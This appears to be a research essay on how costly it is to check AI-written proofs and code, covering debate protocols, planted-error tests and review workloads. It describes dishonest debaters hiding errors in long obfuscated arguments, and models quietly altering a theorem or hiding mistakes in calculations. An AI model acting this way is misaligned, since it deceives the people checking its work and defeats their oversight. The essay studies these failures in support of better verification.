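In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on experiments in which people debated questions, including physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often support a false conclusion with a long argument whose steps were mostly plausible. At least one step was false, but neither debater could identify it. They call this an obfuscated argument.

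RSA-2048, for example, is a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes, and nobody is known to have found them, but a quick test shows that it isn't prime. Suppose a dishonest debater claims it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges and says none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent knows this is false for some range, but repeatedly choosing the right range would amount to finding a factor.

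Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in practice, because a judge could see that searching for factors is much harder than following the honest argument. They found the physics arguments more worrying because the dishonest ones had no such obvious sign. The debaters built them roughly as follows:

1. Start with the answer to be defended.
2. Choose a relevant claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong.
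3. Argue that the claim is true and that it implies the answer.
4. Defend the new claim in the same way, and repeat.

If the answer is false but one of the later claims is true, there must be a faulty inference somewhere between them, though the debater doesn't need to know where. If all the claims are false, the debater has many false assumptions to draw on, which make the answer easier to defend.

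Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. In one of the honest physics arguments, the debaters had written out about 30 steps, which was less than half of the total. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident in an individual claim to favour the honest side. Someone who is 99% sure of each of 30 independent steps should be only 74% sure that they are all right, and only 13% sure if there are 200 steps. A dishonest critic can therefore claim that a sound argument probably contains an error somewhere, just as an honest critic does about an obfuscated one.

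Simple debate fails here because Bob has to choose where to look. In an argument with 1,024 steps, ten rounds of halving lead to a single step. If one step is false and Bob can only guess, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it, the same as if he checked one step at random.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can then be trusted only for arguments short enough to check by random sampling, or robust enough that only many errors would make them wrong. If there is time to check every step, the debaters may as well write out the whole argument for a checker to read. The evidence that people can build obfuscated arguments is a set of examples, which doesn't show how often another expert would fail to find the error.

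A later protocol requires debaters to write out the complete argument in a form that a human could judge. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) prove that an honest debater can win under this protocol with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses vastly more. But as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, the version a human could judge may be far too long to write, even when the AI's own version is short.

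### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep the debate short without requiring anyone to find the hidden error. Their protocol gives the two debaters different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question and divides the argument into a few smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each claim is true.
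3. The prover chooses a claim whose probability seems wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The prover divides that claim in turn, and the process repeats until the claims are simple enough for a human to judge.
5. In each round, the prover gains points for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's error, and more points for larger errors. A wrong prediction loses points.

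Suppose the prover makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably choose a true claim, for which the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the error among ten further claims, the estimate will probably be off by about one point, so the prover gains little by hiding an error that neither side can find.

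Here the prover loses if nobody can find the error, whereas in simple debate the critic does. This protects the judge against obfuscated arguments, but the prover can also lose with a sound argument, because the estimator can assign low probabilities to many true claims.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can still win if it can answer every smaller question correctly and the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities have only a limited effect on the conclusion. If each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may be wrong with probability at most ρε, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

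If a conclusion depends on all of five claims, ρ is 5. Each claim could be wrong 20% of the time, and if no two were ever wrong at once, the conclusion would fail every time. If any three of the five claims are enough to support the conclusion, it can fail only when at least three are wrong at once, and ρ is 5/3.

The difference grows with every level of the argument. The number of debates needed before training gives the debaters a useful signal is roughly proportional to ρ raised to the power of the number of levels. If each claim splits into five at each of four levels, there are 5⁴ = 625 basic claims. If every claim is necessary, the number of debates is also proportional to 625, so the protocol saves little. If any three of each five are enough, the number of debates is proportional to (5/3)⁴, or about 8.

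Mathematical proofs often depend on every step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that they may be the unstable kind. They raise the option of having debaters prove mathematical claims in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check each step, and using debate for less exact claims. Debate seems better suited to conclusions that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence, such as a body of medical studies.

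The protocol remains safe when an argument is unstable, in that the estimator can still win against a dishonest prover. However, the protocol may raise a false alarm by rejecting a sound argument.

The theorem's bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of claims in each round. This factor is about 33,000 for five claims and a billion for ten. The theorem shows that a suitable estimator exists, but the procedure used to construct it needs the true answers and can't be run in practice. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a good estimator. The guarantee covers average performance over a set of questions, so it doesn't ensure that the judge gets any particular question right.

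The main theorem was itself incorrect in an earlier preprint because of a natural error. The preprint defined stability in terms of the wrong kind of probability. Three of the authors found and fixed the mistake, and the July 2026 version has the corrected definition.

### Predictions for planted-error experiments

Experimenters could test the model of checking time by planting a local error in a proof and adding sound, unrelated steps. If the false-alarm rate per step stays the same, the time needed for a given detection rate should grow in proportion to the number of steps. (The false-alarm rate per proof would still rise, because false alarms add up.) If the time grows faster than that, the individual checks are also getting harder.

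Repeated checks can test whether the errors are equally hard to find. If a checker misses 20% of them each time and its attempts are independent, it should miss 4% after two attempts and 0.8% after three. If the miss rate instead levels off at 10%, the remaining errors are probably beyond the checker's ability. The results for o3 on published papers suggest that errors differ greatly in difficulty.

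The work on learned verifiers predicts that tolerating a few misses could greatly reduce false alarms, so experimenters should test a critic at several levels of strictness. They should also plant errors in revisions that a model writes after a critic has wrongly rejected its work, because a critic that does well on a fixed set of texts could do worse on these revisions.

Spot checking should work much better when a text contains several planted errors. A reader who examines a random tenth of a paper has a 10% chance of seeing the error if there is only one, but a 77% chance of seeing at least one if there are 14, as in each paper in the BMJ trial. Results from a test with many errors per text are therefore weak evidence about whether a reader would reject a paper with only one.

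Listing the earlier steps that each step depends on should help checkers find global errors that are contradictions between connected passages. It should help much less with global errors that are missing cases. Finding those should depend more on whether the checker could have worked out the full list of cases alone.

Debate should help a judge most when the critic can locate the error. An experimenter could test this by telling some critics where the planted error is and telling others only that the conclusion is false. In the first group, the judge's work should grow slowly as the argument gets longer. In the second, critics who can't find the error should do no better than random spot checks.

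Planted errors are less suitable for studying obfuscated arguments, because their location is known and the text around them wasn't written to hide them. A closer test would have a model build a long argument for a false conclusion, then have experts read every step to find the flaw. That would be expensive, but without such a test, good results on ordinary planted errors could make debate look more reliable than it is.

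Prover-estimator debate should be able to accept a sound argument that has overlapping support and reject a version whose conclusion is false. If a proof depends on every step, however, the protocol may reject both the original and the flawed version, which would give a balanced accuracy of about 50%.

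## What checking costs in practice

A computer algebra program can test an equation in about 25 milliseconds. A language model can write more text checking its answer to a primary-school maths question than it wrote solving it. Human checking usually takes the most time, and a person may need hours to read carefully what a model wrote in minutes.

### Hours of human checking

The people who reviewed short programs for the CriticGPT experiments spent a median of about 50 minutes on each. For the checking cost ratio to be below 0.5, writing such a program from scratch would have to take more than 100 minutes, which seems long for a program of well under 100 lines.

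For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit and colleagues needed more than 500 hours of expert work to label 200 AI-written olympiad solutions, or about 16 minutes per step and two and a half hours per solution. The total covers an initial labelling and three rounds of review, so if all four took equally long, each pass through a solution took just under 40 minutes.

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad get two sessions of four and a half hours for six problems, or 90 minutes per problem, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. At that rate, the ratio is about 0.4 for a single reading and 1.7 for the full labelling. The comparison is rough because the annotators had official solutions to consult, and most of them would probably need much longer than a contestant to solve the problems.

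The ratio also depends on who would redo the work. Gemini 2.5 Pro took at most 15 minutes to produce one of these solutions, so the full labelling took at least ten times as long as generating another. But only 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout, so someone would need almost five attempts on average to get a correct one, and would have to check them to find it.

### Tokens spent on solving and checking

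Researchers can compare the two amounts of work more easily for language models, because they can count the tokens. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answer questions and then check each answer. They instructed it to run at least two tests, such as substituting the answer into the original equation or solving the problem another way, and to correct the answer if a test failed.

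| Questions | Tokens to solve | Extra tokens to check | Ratio | Accuracy before checking | Accuracy after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 4,313 | 3,812 | 0.88 | 59.0% | 75.5% |
| GSM8K (primary-school maths) | 1,180 | 1,752 | 1.48 | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 2,234 | 2,560 | 1.15 | 76.5% | 72.3% |

The extra tokens include any corrections, so the ratios somewhat overstate how many tokens checking alone takes. One of the suggested tests was to solve the problem again, so ratios this close to 1 are not surprising. They are in the same range as the 0.874 that Zhao and colleagues measured for GPT-6 Astra's checks of arithmetic steps, and well below the 8.47 that Gupta and colleagues measured for a system that rewrites answers as many small steps.

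Checking made the everyday-knowledge answers worse. The model changed 5.9% of all answers from right to wrong and only about 1.8% from wrong to right. On GSM8K, the two kinds of change cancelled out.

The improvement on MATH500 is less impressive than it looks because many of the first attempts had reached the token limit before they were finished. In those cases, the "check" completed the solution rather than finding an error in it. When Dip and colleagues instead doubled the limit for the first attempt, accuracy rose to 76.0% with 5,124 tokens per problem, compared with 75.5% and 8,125 tokens for solving and then checking.

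They also trained a small model to predict which answers would benefit from a check. On MATH500, checking only the 48% of answers it selected gave slightly higher accuracy than checking all of them. On GSM8K, it selected 3%, and accuracy rose to 94.5%. Simple signs, such as whether the first attempt had run out of tokens, worked almost as well as the trained model. But giving the answering model a higher token limit for its first attempt was about as accurate as this selective checking and used fewer tokens overall.

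Some kinds of code seem to take much less work to check. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a reviewer that OpenAI trained for its coding agent, Codex. They varied how many tokens the reviewer could use to look for known serious bugs. It found a large share of the bugs with a small fraction of the tokens spent on writing the code. Additional tokens mostly reduced false alarms.

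Their explanation is that writing a correct change can require a broad search, whereas one well-chosen test may be enough to show that a change is wrong. But the known bugs were ones that an earlier review model had flagged and people had then confirmed. The evaluation therefore measured how much effort a model needs to find bugs that a similar model had already found, and bugs that both models would miss may take far more effort to find.

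When the reviewer had few tokens, it also did worse on Codex's code than on human code. The researchers suggest that model-written code may be harder to check. If so, a ratio measured on human work would be too low for AI-written work, which is what developers most want to check automatically.

### Comparing verification rates with solution rates

Pandit and colleagues examined whether verifying is easier than solving by having three models check their own olympiad solutions. On all but a few problems, the share of steps that a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. The researchers take this as a hopeful sign that a verifier may not need to be as powerful as the model that wrote the solution.

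However, a model can do well on this comparison without checking anything. Suppose it writes 100 steps, 58 of them correct, and then accepts every step. Its verdicts are right for 58 steps, so its verification rate equals its solution rate. If it rejects just one flawed step and accepts the rest, its verification rate rises to 59%, and verification looks easier than solving.

Llama 3.3 70B accepted 98% of the correct steps in *Hard2Verify* but rejected only 10% of the flawed ones. It gave the right verdict on about 61% of all steps, compared with the 58% it would have got right by accepting every step. A model does better than accepting everything whenever it rejects more flawed steps than correct ones.

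The strict labels also helped the verifier. Any step that depended on an earlier mistake counted as flawed, so a model that noticed an error in the fourth of nine steps could get five more verdicts right by rejecting the later steps that relied on it.

Neither rate measures how much effort checking takes. A model would get the same two percentages even if it used ten times as many tokens to check a solution as to write it. To compare the effort of checking and writing, researchers would have to measure the checking cost ratio.

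### Paying for more passes

One way to catch more errors is to check a text several times. Suppose that each pass costs a fifth as much as redoing the work and misses half of the errors. How much further passes help depends on whether the verifier can see every error:

| Passes | Cost relative to redoing the work | Errors missed if passes are independent | Errors missed if a fifth are invisible to the verifier |
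|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 25% | 31% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 13% | 24% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 3% | 21% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.1% | 20% |

In the last column, the verifier cannot see a fifth of the errors and each pass misses 37.5% of the rest, so the first pass misses half of all errors. That is the same result as when the verifier can see every error, so the user cannot tell the two cases apart after one pass. Five passes cost as much as redoing the work, and they miss 3% of the errors if the verifier can see them all, or 21% if a fifth are invisible. In the 21% case, more passes cannot bring the miss rate below 20%.

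Extra passes also add false alarms whenever a single objection is enough to reject a text.

Once the miss rate stops falling, using a different checker is likely to be more worthwhile than running the same one again. In Litvak's test, the systems together caught considerably more planted errors than the best one alone.

Pandit and colleagues compared longer checks with repeated ones. They scored verifiers by the harmonic mean of the share of correct steps accepted and the share of flawed steps rejected. Reasoning at length instead of briefly raised gpt-oss-120B's score from 61 to 75 and gpt-oss-20B's from 60 to 71. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 brief checks by gpt-oss-20B barely helped.

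They suggest that brief checks are too rushed, because a verifier has to work through the steps in order. The voting rule may also help explain the result. If a brief check has a 30% chance of catching a particular error, a majority of 15 independent checks will catch it only 5% of the time. So the result is evidence against majority voting, but not necessarily against repeated checks.

### Cheap checks that catch some errors

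The work needed to check an answer can depend on the particular mistake, even when the question stays the same. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give the example of 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127. If a calculator reports 138, the checker can reject it from the last digit alone. If it reports 137, the last digit is right, and the checker may have to redo the whole calculation.

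Kawada and Kellis tested 12 models on questions from eight domains, showing a proposed answer with each question. Some physics answers violate a conservation law or have the wrong sign, and a model can notice these errors quickly. For some questions about molecular sequences, a model has to scan much more of the material. The models were most likely to act on a correct rejection in domains where checking took the least work.

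But even an easy check is useful only if the model acts on the result. On logic problems, when models had correctly rejected an answer in a separate trial, they still used it 93% to 100% of the time. Checking an answer to these problems only requires going through the conditions one by one, so the effort of checking can't be the main reason. A verifier may therefore look more useful when a developer tests it on its own than it will be as part of a larger system.

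A program outside the model can make checks both cheap and hard to ignore. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, describe one that reads a model's mathematics as the model writes it:

1. The program picks out each completed equation.
2. It calculates both sides, substituting sample values for any variables.
3. If the two sides disagree, it stops the model and deletes whatever came after the equation.
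4. It adds a note that the equation is wrong, and the model continues from there.

Each check takes 22 to 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Across three open models, the method used 6% to 7% more tokens per answer, mainly because the models had to redo the faulty steps. Accuracy improved most for Qwen3-30B, from 62.4% to 68.0%.

Even in that case, the number of wrong answers fell by only about 15%. The program checks each equation in isolation, so it misses cases where a model has misread the question or chosen the wrong method. It would also miss the word "open" in the boundedness theorem, because there is no false equation.

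Results that somebody already knows can also make checking easy. In *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics*, Padhi (2026) reports solving five problems over two months with Anthropic's Claude. His only university mathematics course was multivariable calculus. Claude supplied the ideas, proofs and code, while Padhi chose the problems, ran the computations and looked for ways to test the results.

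He describes Claude's typical failure as "fluent, plausible, incorrect output". On one problem, Claude produced a chain of five steps, each checked only against the one before. A 20-line script then compared the final formula with seven independently calculated values, and all seven matched. If the formula had been wrong, the script would probably have revealed the error with almost no effort.

Matching a few known values doesn't prove a formula. Padhi found another pattern that held for five consecutive values and failed at the sixth. A sign error in one calculation corrupted two days of output before he found it, and he says the worst episodes were those in which he had put off a check. These are one person's recollections, and the mathematics still needs independent review.

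### Proof assistants and tests

In a proof assistant such as Lean, a small program does the final check of a proof, so the check takes almost no human effort. Unless that program has a bug, it will reject any attempted proof of the false open-interval version of the boundedness theorem, however long the proof is or however well its author has hidden the mistake.

But somebody first has to translate the proof into Lean. This is taking less work as models learn to do it. *Theorist Toolbox* cites a project that translated large parts of a topology textbook into about 130,000 lines of formal mathematics in roughly two weeks. It also notes that economic theory, its own subject, isn't yet routinely formalised, so researchers there have to combine several weaker checks.

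In September 2026, OpenAI said that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. The model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and 17 hours to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. These figures give a ratio of checking time to solving time of about 0.19, which would be remarkably low for such a difficult proof. But they are OpenAI's own figures, and they don't include the time mathematicians need to confirm what the model has proved.

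This check is necessary because a formal proof can be valid but prove the wrong theorem. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that a model may rewrite a question to make it easier to prove, without showing that the two versions are equivalent. If a model restored "closed" in the altered boundedness theorem without telling the user, Lean would correctly accept the proof, and the user might then believe the false version.

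A faulty definition can cause the same problem. If the Lean file defined a bounded function as one whose individual values are all finite, the open-interval version would be true and trivial to prove. A reader has to check the theorem statement and any new definitions it uses.

The human checker usually has far less to read, though. In August 2026, OpenAI released full or partial solutions to ten long-standing problems, with Lean versions of the proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that checking the translation means reading 12 formal statements instead of 249 pages. A proof can become much longer while its theorem stays the same length, so the human part of the checking cost ratio can fall as formal proofs get longer.

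Tests do something similar for programs, but less thoroughly. They take little effort to run, but they cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try. In the holiday program that Braz and colleagues gave to reviewers, a single test with a negative number would have exposed the flaw that most of them missed, but thinking to try a negative number was the hard part of the review.

Tests can also be wrong. Many of the checking programs that models wrote for Yin and colleagues rejected valid solutions, so someone has to spend time checking the tests too.

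### Reviewing code at scale

A reported bug costs a developer time even if the review itself was free. Trębacz and colleagues estimate the value of showing a comment to a developer as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that assessing a comment takes ten minutes and that a false alarm wastes another 20. If the bug would take five hours to deal with later, the comment is worth showing when it has more than about a 9% chance of being right. If the bug would take only 15 minutes, the threshold rises to 86%.

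For this reason, OpenAI made its reviewer report fewer problems, accepting that it would miss more bugs. OpenAI makes the opposite choice for automatic checks during training, where no person has to read the false alarms. The same model could therefore have very different miss rates in the two settings, so a single detection rate would not describe it well.

Codex's reviewer commented on 36% of the code changes that Codex wrote entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments led to a further change. For changes written by people, 53% of the reviewer's comments did. These percentages roughly measure how often comments are useful, but not how many bugs the reviewer missed. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside OpenAI. If people spent 50 minutes on each, they would need more than 80,000 hours a day.

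*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to human review at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers to double their output with AI. The study covers the work of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company measured output in pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes to a program.

By the end of the study, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request had also grown, from 35 changed lines to 61.

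| Type of review | Share of pull requests at the start | Share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. About 11 of the 100 received no human review, compared with about 99 of the 310.

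The company's spending shows why human review became the bottleneck. In April 2026, developers each spent an average of $856 on tokens for Claude Code, the main AI tool, and opened about 44 pull requests, which works out to roughly $19 per pull request. At $100 an hour, $19 pays for less than 12 minutes of a reviewer's time. Tokens are only part of the cost of producing the code, because it also takes some of the developer's time.

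Quality did not obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after adding AI-written code. Automated review may have been catching most of the serious bugs, or people may not yet have noticed the bugs it missed. He and colleagues caution that their measures can miss defects and maintenance problems. Planting a few known bugs in code awaiting review would have given more direct evidence.

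Human review has held up better in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it.

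Automated review may save people less time than expected. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which developers who used AI review were no less likely than other developers to struggle to keep up with the number of reviews. Developers who were already overloaded may have been more likely to adopt AI review, which would hide some of its benefit. But developers who use it still have to read its comments and decide which ones are right.

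### Hundreds of new proofs

Mathematicians now face a similar backlog. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems and that most results took the equivalent of about three hours of computation in ChatGPT Pro.

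At two and a half hours per manuscript, the time it took to label an olympiad solution, a mathematician would need about 1,800 hours to check them all. This is probably a large underestimate, because research papers are generally longer and harder to follow than olympiad solutions.

Lean makes checking much less work, but only for some of the results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal version so far. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the others could contain errors.

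Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one also affected the other two. It revised another 14 to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. At least 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%, therefore needed correcting. The true share is probably higher, because nobody could read most of the manuscripts carefully in a day.

The ten results from August give some idea of how the cost of checking a proof compares with the cost of finding one. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000, or $200 each. The estimate excludes preparing the manuscripts and translating the proofs into Lean. At $50 an hour, $200 pays for four hours of a mathematician's time, but experts spent days going through the paper.

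Some of that time went to questions that Lean can't answer. Scientific American's coverage of the August release reports that two of the most exciting results used existing ideas without properly citing them. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, also in Scientific American, cites experts on a different problem, in which models hide a crucial mistake in a long calculation or cite a known result as if it were stronger than it is. A formal proof can rule out a mistake in the calculation, but it doesn't show whether the ideas are new.

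Readers also have to check the attempts that fail. First Proof is a set of ten research-level problems for testing AI systems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that it is hard to tell whether a solution is correct without expert review. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American that the models had together solved perhaps eight of the problems in the first round, but had also produced thousands of pages of "garbage". If only one attempt in ten is right, an expert has to reject nine on average for each correct proof, and the checking cost ratio should include that work.
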